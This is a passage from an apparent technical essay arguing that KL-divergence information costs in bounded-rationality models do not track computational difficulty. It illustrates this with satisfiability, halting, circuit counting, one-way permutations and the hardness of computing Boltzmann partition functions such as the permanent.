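The best reply to these examples is that they use the wrong default. A computer that has copied sensor readings to signs for years does it without deliberating, so its default should be to copy, with a different distribution over actions for each state. The divergence is then zero, and it measures only new deliberation. Ortega and colleagues come close to this reply when they discuss an agent that already knows the best option. Its default puts all the probability on that option, and it inspects no others.

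The reply fits some human behaviour well. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) analysed an experiment in which people followed a marked route through a virtual maze five times and then had to find their own way between landmarks. They treated the practised route as the default because they assumed people can follow it with little effort.

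But a default that contains a known rule may not contain closely related rules. Lancia and colleagues note that following the practised route backwards has a high information cost in their model, which they concede is "not necessarily plausible". The signs are another example. If copying is the default and the computer now has to light the signs for clear roads, it only has to flip each bit, but the default gives the flipped string probability zero, so the divergence is infinite.

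It would be circular to defend the divergence by adding the reversed rule to the default, along with anything else the agent can derive from its knowledge with little computation. The modeller would have to know how much computation each rule takes before choosing the default, and the divergence was supposed to stand in for that quantity.

The reply also assigns zero KL divergence to every known rule, however much time or memory the rule takes to run. With the right defaults, the divergence is zero for copying, for the 2.5 MiB table and for a rule that runs for an hour before each decision. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2016 paper that uses a state-dependent prior, describes an agent with α = 0 as having "no computational resources", so that it acts on its prior. If the prior is the lookup table, this agent still needs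 2.5 MiB of memory and a way to search it.

Many defaults fall between one that ignores the state and one that contains the whole rule. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), a paper on agents that learn from rewards, derives the best default policy when some information is hidden from it. This default follows the agent's average behaviour across all the situations in which the default receives the same information. For "copy the state", a default that receives 15 of the 20 sensor readings copies those 15 bits and picks the other 5 at random, so the divergence is 5 bits. The divergence is 20 bits if the default receives no readings and zero if it receives all of them, although the computer runs the same program in every case.

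Gottwald and Braun offer a way to penalize state-dependent defaults. In their multi-step model, one unit can select the default that another unit uses, and the objective penalizes the information that the selecting unit processes. To copy the state, a selector could read the sensors and pick one of 1,048,576 defaults, each of which always produces one particular string. The selector would then incur the 20-bit penalty instead of the second unit. Gottwald and Braun describe such a collection of defaults as an ensemble of agents. For the arbitrary mapping, the ensemble would contain about a million agents, each always producing one string, and the objective has no penalty for storing them.

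### Charging for the default itself

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, add a penalty for the description length of the default policy. Their agent maximises reward minus this penalty and a second one for the divergence of its actual policy from the default. Adding a rule to the default therefore makes its description longer and increases the first penalty. In one simulation, they trained an agent to navigate to whichever of two goals was cued, with one goal cued more often than the other. When they then removed the part of the agent that could override the default, it went to the more frequent goal even when the other was cued, because the default had learned only the common behaviour and the rare one required deliberation.

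This objective distinguishes copying from the lookup table, which the divergence alone could not do. Suppose that a bit of stored program counts as much as a bit of divergence, and that the divergence adds up over decisions. If the copying program is 200 bits long, moving it into the default saves 20 bits per decision, which makes up for the program's length after 10 decisions. For the lookup table, this takes 1,048,576 decisions, one for each entry. An agent that will make a few thousand decisions should therefore learn to copy but shouldn't memorise the whole table.

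No general method can find the shortest description of a policy, so Moskovitz and colleagues use a penalty on the connections of a simulated neural network as an approximation. An agent can also store knowledge outside its default policy. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes an agent that stores a map of how close each place is to every other under a default policy of moving at random. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, the map holds about 10,000 numbers. Once the agent has computed the map, it can find the shortest path between any two squares with little further work. An agent without the map could reach the same policy by a long search, and its divergence from the random default would be the same.

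Description length doesn't include running time either. A program that played perfect chess by examining every possible line of play could be quite short. An agent with that program as its default would incur a small penalty for storing it and none for following it, even though no existing computer could finish computing the first move.

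## Can a policy close to the default be expensive to compute?

Suppose the default answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin. A policy that always gives the right answer puts probability 1 on an action that the coin gives probability 1/2, so its divergence is log₂ 2, or exactly 1 bit, in every state and for every question. The deterministic policies for the 20 road signs all had a divergence of 20 bits, and some of them took only 20 steps. Some policies with a divergence of 1 bit take far longer, and no program can compute others.

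### Satisfiability

Suppose a traffic office can open or close three roads, A, B and C, under three rules. At least one of A and B must be open, A may be open only if C is, and B and C may not both be open. In logical notation, the rules are:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The formula is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the roads obeys all the rules. The office can open A and C and close B. With three roads, a person can check all eight settings. With 300 roads there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and the worst-case work for every known method grows exponentially with the number of roads. Checking a proposed setting is still quick because it takes one pass through the rules.

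Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a program can translate any other problem in NP into a satisfiability problem in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would therefore let a program solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, such as finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another.

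Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives that Facebook example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he describes P versus NP as still open in December 2026. He believes that the two classes differ, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists agree. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns computations built from additions and multiplications, and proving it doesn't settle P versus NP.

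The policy of answering every satisfiability question correctly has a divergence of 1 bit from the default, but no polynomial-time program can compute it if P ≠ NP. The policy "say yes if the formula has an even number of symbols" also has a divergence of 1 bit, and it can be computed in one pass over the formula. If half the formulas are satisfiable and half have an even number of symbols, the mutual information is also 1 bit for both policies.

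A policy with a lower divergence from the default can take longer to compute than one with a higher divergence. Suppose the computer with 20 signs receives a formula instead of sensor readings. It lights the first sign if the formula is satisfiable and tosses a coin for each of the other 19, so its policy has a divergence of 1 bit. "Always output zeros" has a divergence of 20 bits from the same default but still takes only 20 steps, and the gap in computing time between the two policies grows with the length of the formula.

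The conversion based on random search is no better. It implies that a 1-bit target takes two coin tosses on average, but this is true only if the agent can tell whether a toss gave the right answer.

### Halting

For some yes-or-no questions, no program gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program T could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses T to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if T predicts that the program stops, and stops if T predicts that it doesn't. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if T predicts that it won't. So T is wrong about D, and no program can always tell whether a program will stop.

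The right answers still form a policy, because every program either stops or doesn't. This policy's divergence from a fair coin is 1 bit in every state. Unlike the satisfiability example, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. It shows that no general rule can convert bits of divergence into computing steps, because the rule would have to convert 1 bit into a finite number of steps, and no finite number is enough to compute this policy.

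### Counting circuits

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that most policies are hard to compute, so satisfiability and halting are not exceptions.

A state of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a deterministic yes-or-no policy picks one of two answers for each value, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ such policies. For the 20 road sensors, that is 2 to the power of 1,048,576 policies.

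The next step is to count the small circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and there are 16 ways to do so, such as "and" and "or". Following the method in *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021), one can count circuits by working out how many bits it takes to describe one. Consider circuits with 30,000 gates:

- Four bits specify the type of a gate.
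- Each of its two inputs is either one of the 20 sensor readings or the output of a gate. That makes 30,020 possibilities, so 15 bits specify each input.
- A gate therefore takes 34 bits and the whole circuit 1,020,000, plus 15 bits to say which gate gives the answer.

So there are at most 2^1,020,015 of these circuits. Even if each one computed a different policy, they would cover less than one policy in 2^28,000.

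This count is too high because it includes each circuit once for every possible order of its gates. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) divides by the number of orders, which reduces the description to about 21 bits per gate and shows that even 49,000 gates are too few for nearly all policies. In general, with n sensors, specifying a gate's two inputs takes about 2n bits, and the correction saves about n of them. Since a policy has 2ⁿ answers to get right and each gate takes about n bits to describe, most policies need about 2ⁿ/n gates, or roughly 52,000 for 20 sensors. *Separating Circuits* (2021) recounts Lupanov's 1958 proof that a circuit only slightly larger than this is enough for any policy, so nearly all policies need almost as many gates as the hardest one.

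Every policy in this count has a divergence of 1 bit. The policy "say yes if the first sensor shows a jam" also has a divergence of 1 bit, and it needs no gates. For most of the hard policies, the mutual information is also very close to 1 bit, because about half of their answers are yes.

The number of gates isn't the running time, since a 128-kilobyte lookup table gives any answer in a single step. The argument also doesn't identify a particular hard policy. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), the best lower bound anyone had proved for an explicitly described function was barely above 3n gates, or just over 60 for 20 sensors. The gap between 60 and 52,000 helps explain why P versus NP is still open. Showing that circuits for satisfiability must grow faster than any polynomial would prove P ≠ NP, but the known methods don't yet give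 a lower bound of even 5n.

### Closer than one bit

Policies can be much closer to the default than these and still be hard to compute. These diverge from a fair coin by one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision, so someone could argue that they aren't close to the default.

A policy that gives the right answer to every satisfiability question with probability 0.6 has a divergence of only 0.029 bits from a coin toss. An agent could follow it by solving one formula in five and tossing a coin for the rest. Compared with solving every formula, this would cut the average running time by a factor of about 5 and the divergence by a factor of 34. A cleverer method might save more time, but only up to a point. Running a program for the 0.6 policy 1,000 times on the same formula, with fresh random numbers each time, and taking the majority answer would give a wrong result less than once in 100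 million attempts. An almost perfect policy therefore needs at most about 1,000 times as much running time as the 0.6 policy. The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to one over the divergence, so a policy has to be extremely close to a coin toss in every state before it is sure to be easy to compute.

The average divergence is also small if the agent departs from the default in only a few states. Suppose the state is a long string of bits, with all strings equally likely. If the string starts with ten zeros, the agent reads the rest as a formula and answers correctly whether it is satisfiable. Otherwise it tosses a coin. Only one string in 1,024 starts with ten zeros, so the average divergence is about 0.001 bits, and the mutual information is no higher. A program for this policy could still solve any satisfiability problem, because a user could put ten zeros in front of the formula.

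The share of hard states can also fall as the strings get longer. If the required number of zeros is the square root of the string's length, a string of 10,000 bits must start with 100 zeros, which leaves 9,900 bits for the formula. The average divergence is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰ bits. It tends to zero as the strings get longer, while the worst case stays as hard as satisfiability. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe a similar construction for any set of whole numbers, including one that encodes the halting problem. The construction spreads out the set's members until their share of all whole numbers is zero, and membership remains undecidable if it was undecidable before.

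Rare hard states can still account for most of the average running time. If a formula takes a billion steps and a coin toss takes one, the policy with ten zeros takes nearly a million steps on average, although its KL divergence from the default is 0.001 bits.

When the default policy takes a lot of computation, a policy that takes less can have a higher divergence. Suppose an agent's default is to solve satisfiability formulas and answer correctly with probability 0.99. If the agent tosses a coin instead, its divergence from the default rises from zero to 2.33 bits, so a penalty on divergence penalises it for doing less work.

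### A function and its inverse

The strongest counterexample, which doesn't depend on rare states, is a pair of policies with the same KL divergence from the default in every state and the same mutual information. One is easy to compute, and the other is apparently very hard.

A small version uses the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 11. For exponents from 1 to 10, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each number from 1 to 10 appears once, so the rule is a permutation. The forward policy maps an exponent to its remainder, and the backward policy maps a remainder to its exponent. If the default is uniform over the ten actions, both policies have a divergence of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, in every state. If the ten states are equally likely, both policies produce each action equally often, so the mutual information between state and action is also 3.32 bits.

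If we replace 11 with a 600-digit prime and 2 with a base that still gives a permutation, the forward policy takes a few thousand multiplications, because a program can compute a huge power by repeated squaring. No publicly known method would compute the backward policy in a reasonable time on ordinary computers.

Cryptographers call a function like this one-way. Under the definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a program can compute a one-way function f in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time program can reliably undo it. Given f(x) for a random n-bit string x, any polynomial-time program finds an input that produces f(x) with a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that also maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves.

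If f is a one-way permutation, any formula that uses only the divergence and the mutual information gives the same result for f and its inverse. So does every admissible cost in Gottwald and Braun's sense, because both policies put all their probability on a single action. The two also differ little in program length, because a short program for f can be turned into a short program for its inverse that tries every x until f(x) matches the input. This search takes exponential time.

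These policies have a divergence of n bits, but a theorem that Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 gives a version with 1 bit. Two agents must each say whether two random strings, x and r, both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The first agent sees x and r, so it can count the positions. The second sees f(x) and r. If f is a one-way permutation, no polynomial-time program can do noticeably better than a coin toss at the second agent's task. Both policies have a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin and the same mutual information, almost exactly 1 bit.

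This example assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a program could invert f by finding x one bit at a time, checking at each step whether some x that starts with the bits found so far gives the required output. Even if P ≠ NP, one-way functions might not exist, because the hard cases could be too rare to produce at will.

The assumption also depends on the type of machine. A large quantum computer could run the backward policy efficiently with Shor's algorithm, but the divergence would stay the same. Cryptographers have been switching to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, because they expected these to be hard for quantum computers too. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a new quantum algorithm that solves some highly structured lattice problems in only slightly more than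 polynomial time. The algorithm is too slow to use in practice and doesn't work on less structured lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review of the results by a group of cryptographers, reports no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems. So one candidate for a hard function may turn out to be easy while others remain hard.

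### Are typical cases easy?

The information cost is an average over states, so one can fairly object to comparing it with the worst case. Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity on a similar observation. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) explains that he saw that even NP-hard problems might be easy for most inputs, or for most of those that matter in practice. Fortnow likewise notes that P ≠ NP could be true while satisfiability programs work well on the problems people care about.

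Deciding whether a program halts can be easy in typical cases too. Hamkins and Miasnikov studied a standard Turing machine whose head moves along a tape with a left edge and no right edge. The run ends if the head moves off the left edge, and they don't count this as halting. While a randomly chosen program keeps entering internal states it hasn't used before, the head moves left or right as if by coin toss. A random walk that starts at the edge eventually falls off it with probability 1. As the number n of internal states grows, the share of programs whose head falls off before they reuse a state approaches 100 per cent. A tester can recognise such a program by running it for at most n steps.

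The result depends on the machine, though. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head can't fall off, and the set of easy programs that Hamkins and Miasnikov identify shrinks to the roughly 13.5 per cent that contain no instruction to halt. They also point out that if every text with a syntax error counted as a C++ program, almost all C++ programs would be trivial. Whether typical cases are easy therefore depends on the distribution of cases an agent meets, and the software that a programmer wants to check for freezing isn't a random sample of all programs.

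*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. For any chosen error rate, it shows how to compute a time limit such that a program still running at the limit has less than that chance of ever stopping. An agent could run each program up to the limit, answer "never stops" if it is still running, and rarely be wrong. Neither the limit, which may be very long, nor the error rate appears in the divergence.

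For problems in NP, nobody knows whether hard worst cases imply hard typical cases. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes NP. It builds on Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved, even in the worst case, in about 2 to the power of n/log n steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is fewer than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try everything, but far more than polynomial time. So the satisfiability example might concern only unusual formulas. This objection doesn't apply to the one-way permutation, because its definition is already about random inputs.

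### Small problems and hard questions that agents skip

Another reply is that real agents only face finite problems. For programs up to a fixed length, the answers to the halting problem form a finite list, and an agent that had this list could look them up. Solving the halting problem is only impossible for a single program that must handle inputs of every length.

This is correct, but the list replaces running time with memory, and for states of 100 bits it takes about 1.6 × 10²⁹ bytes. Shannon's argument is about finite problems too, and it implies that for most policies no circuit is much smaller than the list. Someone also has to fill in the list, and no general method can do that for halting at every length.

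Agents can also decline hard questions, like the player in Halpern and Pass's game who takes a dollar instead of testing a long number for primality. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* defines a precise version of this behaviour, the errorless heuristic, which is a program that runs in polynomial time and never gives a wrong answer but can give up on a small share of inputs. A defender could say that such an agent never follows the hard-to-compute policy, so the information cost only needs to track the easier policy it does follow.

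Whether an information cost favors passing over answering depends on the default. Suppose the actions are "yes", "no" and "pass". If the default gives each the same probability, passing every time has a divergence of 1.58 bits, the same as answering every question correctly. If the default passes with probability 0.98 and gives each answer with probability 0.01, the divergence is 0.03 bits for passing and 6.64 bits for answering. An agent that passes more often then has a lower information cost, as it should. But the divergence for answering is 6.64 bits whether the formula in the question has three variables or 300, so the information cost gives the agent a reason to answer fewer questions, but not to skip the hard ones in particular.

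### Information measures for observers with limited time

Some recent work changes the measure of information itself, by limiting the computation available to whoever uses it. Finzi and colleagues start with the entropy of a variable X, which is the average number of bits needed to record its value using the best possible probability model. They then allow only models that a program can run within T steps. Among these programs P, they pick the one that minimises

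|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record X using the program. They call that average the time-bounded entropy and the length of the chosen program the epiplexity, which they interpret as the structure an observer can find in T steps.

A pseudorandom number generator shows how much the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits because an observer with limited time can't find the pattern.

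This measure does distinguish a one-way permutation from its inverse. With ordinary entropy, the total is the same whether an observer predicts x and then f(x), or f(x) and then x. Finzi and colleagues prove that, with polynomial time limits, the total is higher in the order that requires inverting f, by an amount that grows faster than any multiple of log n. They also trained a neural network on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update by a simple rule. Researchers believe the rule used in this experiment is one-way. The network's prediction error reached the theoretical minimum in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

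For the pair of 1-bit policies, the time-bounded entropy of the answers is close to zero per decision when the observer sees x and r, given enough decisions to make the program's length unimportant. It is close to 1 bit per decision for the harder policy, where the observer sees f(x) and r.

KL divergence also has time-limited versions. Ordinary KL divergence determines how fast a statistician can learn to tell two distributions apart, since the chance of mistaking Q for P after m samples falls roughly as 2^(−m × D(P‖Q)). Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Computational relative entropy*, define a version in which the statistician can use only a polynomial number of samples and computing steps. They work with quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case. *Efficient Quantum Measurements* (2025) develops a related family of measures by restricting the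 statistician to efficient measurements.

Meyer and colleagues show that two states can have an infinite KL divergence but a computational divergence of essentially zero. For states that take exponentially many steps to prepare, they prove this without further assumptions. For states that can be prepared efficiently, they assume that there are one-to-one functions that even quantum computers can't invert efficiently.

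However, this divergence can rank policies in the wrong order when it is used to measure how much computation they take. Take the two 1-bit policies again, and suppose that quantum computers can't invert f. An observer who sees x, r and the answer can easily tell right answers from coin tosses, so the computational divergence from the default is 1 bit. An observer who sees f(x) instead of x can't, so the divergence is essentially zero. A penalty based on this divergence would therefore fall on the easy policy and not the hard one. The divergence measures what an observer with limited time can detect, and right answers to a hard question look random to such an observer.

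Time-bounded entropy ranks this pair correctly because its definition includes the time limit. Calculating it for a new policy requires knowing how well the programs that finish within T steps can predict the policy's actions. Finzi and colleagues describe a direct search over programs as intractable and instead estimate the quantity by training neural networks. An analyst who could do the search would already know whether any program computes the policy within T steps.

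## How hard is it to compute the policy that the theory recommends?

A critic can pick policies that are hard to compute, such as answering every satisfiability question correctly. A defender of the information cost can reply that an agent following the theory never adopts most of those policies, because it adopts the Boltzmann policy for its own utilities, default and inverse temperature α. If that policy were always easy to compute when α is low, a limited agent could at least follow the theory's recommendation.

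### Deriving the Boltzmann policy

With information in nats, the partition function and the Boltzmann policy are

Z = Σ Q(a) exp(αU(a))

P*(a) = Q(a) exp(αU(a)) / Z

Taking the logarithm of the second formula and rearranging gives U(a) = (1/α) ln[P*(a)/Q(a)] + (1/α) ln Z. If we put this expression for U(a) into the free energy objective of any policy P, the default probabilities cancel and leave

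F(P) = (1/α) ln Z − (1/α) D(P‖P*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence D(P‖P*) is never negative, and it is zero only when P equals P*. So only the Boltzmann policy P* achieves the maximum value, which is (1/α) ln Z.

For the driver with four routes and α = 1.95, exp(α) is about 7.03, so Z = 0.25 × 7.03 + 0.75 = 2.51. The ring road's share of that sum is 1.76/2.51, or 0.70. The net score is ln(2.51)/1.95, or 0.47, as in the original example.

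### A billion terms or sixty

Every action contributes a term to Z. For the route with 30 left-or-right junctions, a program that adds the terms one at a time has to add more than a billion of them.

It can take a shortcut if utility is additive, meaning that the time a route saves is the total of the times saved at its junctions. The exponential of a total is a product of exponentials, so with a uniform default the sum splits up:

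Z = Π [½ exp(αuᵢ(left)) + ½ exp(αuᵢ(right))]

The program now computes 30 two-term sums and multiplies them. The policy factors in the same way, so the turns are independent.

Some interactions between junctions add little computation. If two left turns in a row add a delay, the program can go through the junctions in order and keep two running totals, one for routes whose latest turn was left and one for those whose latest turn was right. That takes four multiplications per junction. But no general shortcut is known when any junction can affect the value of a turn at any other.

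### Counting solutions by changing the temperature

Take the traffic office with three roads and three rules, and let the utility of a setting be the number of rules it obeys. Of the eight settings, six obey two rules and two obey all three. With a uniform default, and x written for exp(α), this gives

8Z = 6x² + 2x³

Someone who knew only the values of Z could work out how many settings obey every rule. When α is 0, ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4, x is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 8Z is 8, 40, 108 and 224. The differences between neighbouring values of 8Z are 32, 68 and 116, the differences between those are 36 and 48, and the last difference is 12. For a cubic polynomial, the last difference is six times the coefficient of x³, so the coefficient is 2, which means that two settings obey every rule.

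The same procedure works for any formula. With n variables and m clauses, 2ⁿZ is a polynomial in x of degree at most m, and the coefficient of xᵐ is the number of satisfying settings. Exact values of Z at m + 1 inverse temperatures α determine that coefficient. These inverse temperatures can be moderate, since for 1,000 clauses the largest is ln 1,001, or about 6.9.

A program that computed Z exactly in polynomial time could therefore count the satisfying settings of any formula. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the count is zero. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), recalls Toda's proof that a program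 with access to #P answers could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, so #P-hard problems are probably much harder than those in NP.

Recent work has lowered the estimate of how long counting solutions takes. The exponential-time hypothesis held that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a new algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm also counts solutions, for any fixed clause length, in about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. That grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn) but faster than any polynomial.

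With this utility, the problem is also hard for an agent without information constraints, since finding a setting that obeys the most rules is NP-hard. A small change to the utility makes that agent's task trivial. Suppose n towns each choose one of two railway gauges, and the utility is the number of neighbouring pairs that choose the same one. The agent can then maximise utility by giving every town the same gauge. The Boltzmann policy for this problem is the ferromagnetic Ising model from physics, with towns as atoms and gauges as magnetic directions.

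Jerrum and Sinclair proved in 1993 that computing the normaliser Z of the ferromagnetic Ising model exactly is #P-hard. They also gave a randomised algorithm that approximates Z to within any chosen percentage, in time polynomial in n and in the inverse of the error. *An FPRAS for the Ferromagnetic Ising Model* (Oveis Gharan, 2024) presents the algorithm as a classic result. So no efficient way to compute Z exactly is known, but Z can be estimated efficiently, and the best action is easy to find.

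### Twenty workers and twenty jobs

The railway example makes the unconstrained agent's problem a little too easy. In a more realistic case, a manager has to assign 20 jobs to 20 workers, one each. Worker i produces a value w(i, j) in job j, and the utility of an assignment is the total value. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible assignments, and the default gives each the same probability.

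Standard algorithms find the best assignment of n workers to jobs in roughly n³ steps, or about 8,000 for 20 workers. They add one worker at a time and move earlier workers to other jobs where that raises the total.

The Boltzmann policy for the same problem has

Z = (1/20!) Σ Π exp(αw(i, σ(i)))

where the sum is over all assignments σ, the product is over the workers, and σ(i) is the job of worker i. Apart from the factor 1/20!, this is the permanent of the matrix with exp(αw(i, j)) in row i and column j.

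The permanent looks like the determinant. For two workers, with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A program can compute the determinant of a large n × n matrix in about n³ steps, because it can subtract multiples of one row from another to turn most of the entries into zeros without changing the determinant. The same operation changes the permanent. If all four entries are 1, the permanent is 2, but subtracting the first row from the second leaves a row of zeros and makes the permanent 0.

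The best general methods for computing a permanent exactly take about n × 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of workers. For 20 workers that is 21 million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a moment. For 60 workers it is about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps. Finding the best assignment for 60 workers takes only around 216,000 steps.

Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete, meaning #P-hard and itself in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1. The manager's matrix contains exponentials, which are never 0, but the interpolation method extends the hardness result to such matrices. Let w(i, j) be 1 if worker i is qualified for job j and 0 otherwise. Then 20! × Z is a polynomial in exp(α), and the coefficient of exp(α)^20 is the number of assignments in which everyone is qualified, which is the permanent of the table of 0s and 1s. Exact values of Z at 21 different values of α determine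 this coefficient.

In this problem, the policy of an agent with unlimited resources takes about n³ steps to compute, while the exact normaliser of the "bounded" agent's policy takes more than polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Yet the unlimited agent's policy has the higher divergence. If one assignment is best, always choosing it has a divergence of 61.1 bits from the uniform default, which is the maximum, and every Boltzmann policy with a finite α has less.

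### What the proof of VP ≠ VNP rules out

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 are directly about the permanent, but they settle how hard Z is to compute for only one kind of machine.

An algebraic circuit starts from the entries of a matrix and some constants, and combines them by addition and multiplication. It can reuse intermediate results as often as it likes. VP is the set of families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of a VP polynomial over every 0–1 setting of some extra variables, and such a sum can have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant showed that if it were in VP, so would be everything else in VNP. (This holds except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, and the permanent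 equals the determinant.)

Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0. Aaronson writes that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ. The lower bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, so no family of polynomial-size circuits computes the permanent of every matrix. It also rules out rewriting the permanent as the determinant of a polynomially larger matrix whose entries are constants plus multiples of the original entries.

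An ordinary program can do things that these circuits can't, such as compare two numbers or read a single digit. Fortnow says that VP ≠ VNP does not separate the corresponding classes for ordinary computation. As an example of the difference, he notes that a randomised program can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit in VP always outputs zero, but testing whether a simple circuit of "and" and "or" gates always outputs false is as hard as satisfiability. The theorem concerns exact computation, so it doesn't rule out fast approximations. It also has little bearing on small cases. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound for 20 workers would be about 130 operations, fewer than the 400 entries in the matrix, and it would exceed n³ only above 134 million workers.

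It also does not show, on its own, that finding the best assignment is easier than computing Z on the same machine, because the algorithm for the best assignment relies on comparisons. For ordinary computers, that ranking depends on Valiant's 1979 result and on the unproved belief that #P has no polynomial-time solution. The belief is safe by the standards of the field, since it follows from P ≠ NP. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential-time hypothesis fell, and the new proofs raised it to 96.

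### Computing Z, a probability, a sample or the best action

The manager can act without knowing Z, because an agent with a Boltzmann policy only has to produce one assignment with the right probability, which can be much easier than calculating that probability.

Calculating the exact probability of a given assignment is as hard as calculating Z. The probability is Q(a) exp(αU(a)) / Z, and everything except Z is easy to work out, so anyone who knew the probability could get Z by division. Comparing two assignments is easy, though, because Z cancels. Under a uniform default, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(α(U(a) − U(b))).

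A program can use those ratios to draw a sample. It starts with any assignment and repeatedly proposes to swap the jobs of two randomly chosen workers. It accepts every swap that raises utility, and it accepts one that lowers utility by L with probability exp(−αL). In the long run, it visits each assignment with its Boltzmann probability. But it may have to run for a very long time, because two good assignments may be many swaps apart, with only bad ones between them, and the program can stay near one for a very long time before it reaches the other.

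Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda solved this problem in 2004 with a random walk that also visits incomplete assignments, in which one worker and one job are left over. They adjust the weights so that the walk keeps returning to complete assignments. For any matrix without negative entries, the walk samples from almost exactly the right distribution in time polynomial in n. Their bound on that time grew roughly as n¹⁰. For 20 workers this is about 10¹³ steps, far more than the 21 million of the exact method, but the approximation is faster when n is large.

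Approximate samples can also be used to estimate Z. The program draws many assignments, finds the job that worker 1 has most often, and records the fraction of assignments in which worker 1 has it. It then gives worker 1 that job, draws new samples for the other 19 workers, and continues in the same way until everyone has a job. The product of the 20 fractions estimates the probability of the final assignment a, and dividing Q(a) exp(αU(a)) by that product gives an estimate of Z. Estimates of Z can also be used to draw samples. *Approximating Pairwise Correlations in the Ising Model* (2018) recounts how Randall and Wilson did this for the ferromagnetic Ising model, using Jerrum and Sinclair's estimates of Z.

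Samples are less useful for estimating very small quantities. The same paper points out that repeated sampling estimates the correlation between two sites to within a fixed additive error. If the true correlation is one billionth, a few thousand samples can't distinguish it from zero.

Each task's difficulty depends on the problem, as four cases show. "Easy" here means that the task can be done in polynomial time. The hardness results for approximate sampling assume that randomised programs can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

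| Problem | Best action | Exact Z, or one exact probability | Approximate Z, or an approximate sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 independent turns | easy | easy | easy |
| Workers and jobs | easy | #P-hard | easy |
| Towns that want to match their neighbours | easy | #P-hard | easy at every α |
| Towns that want to differ from their neighbours | NP-hard | #P-hard | easy at low α, hard at high α |

Rejection sampling also avoids computing Z, but its cost is a number of draws, which raises questions of its own.

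### When temperature does track difficulty

Ortega and colleagues describe problems with α near zero as easy and problems with a large α as hard. The manager's problem is an exception, since it is easiest to solve exactly when α is infinite. But in other problems a higher α does make the policy harder to follow, and complexity theorists have located the point where the change happens.

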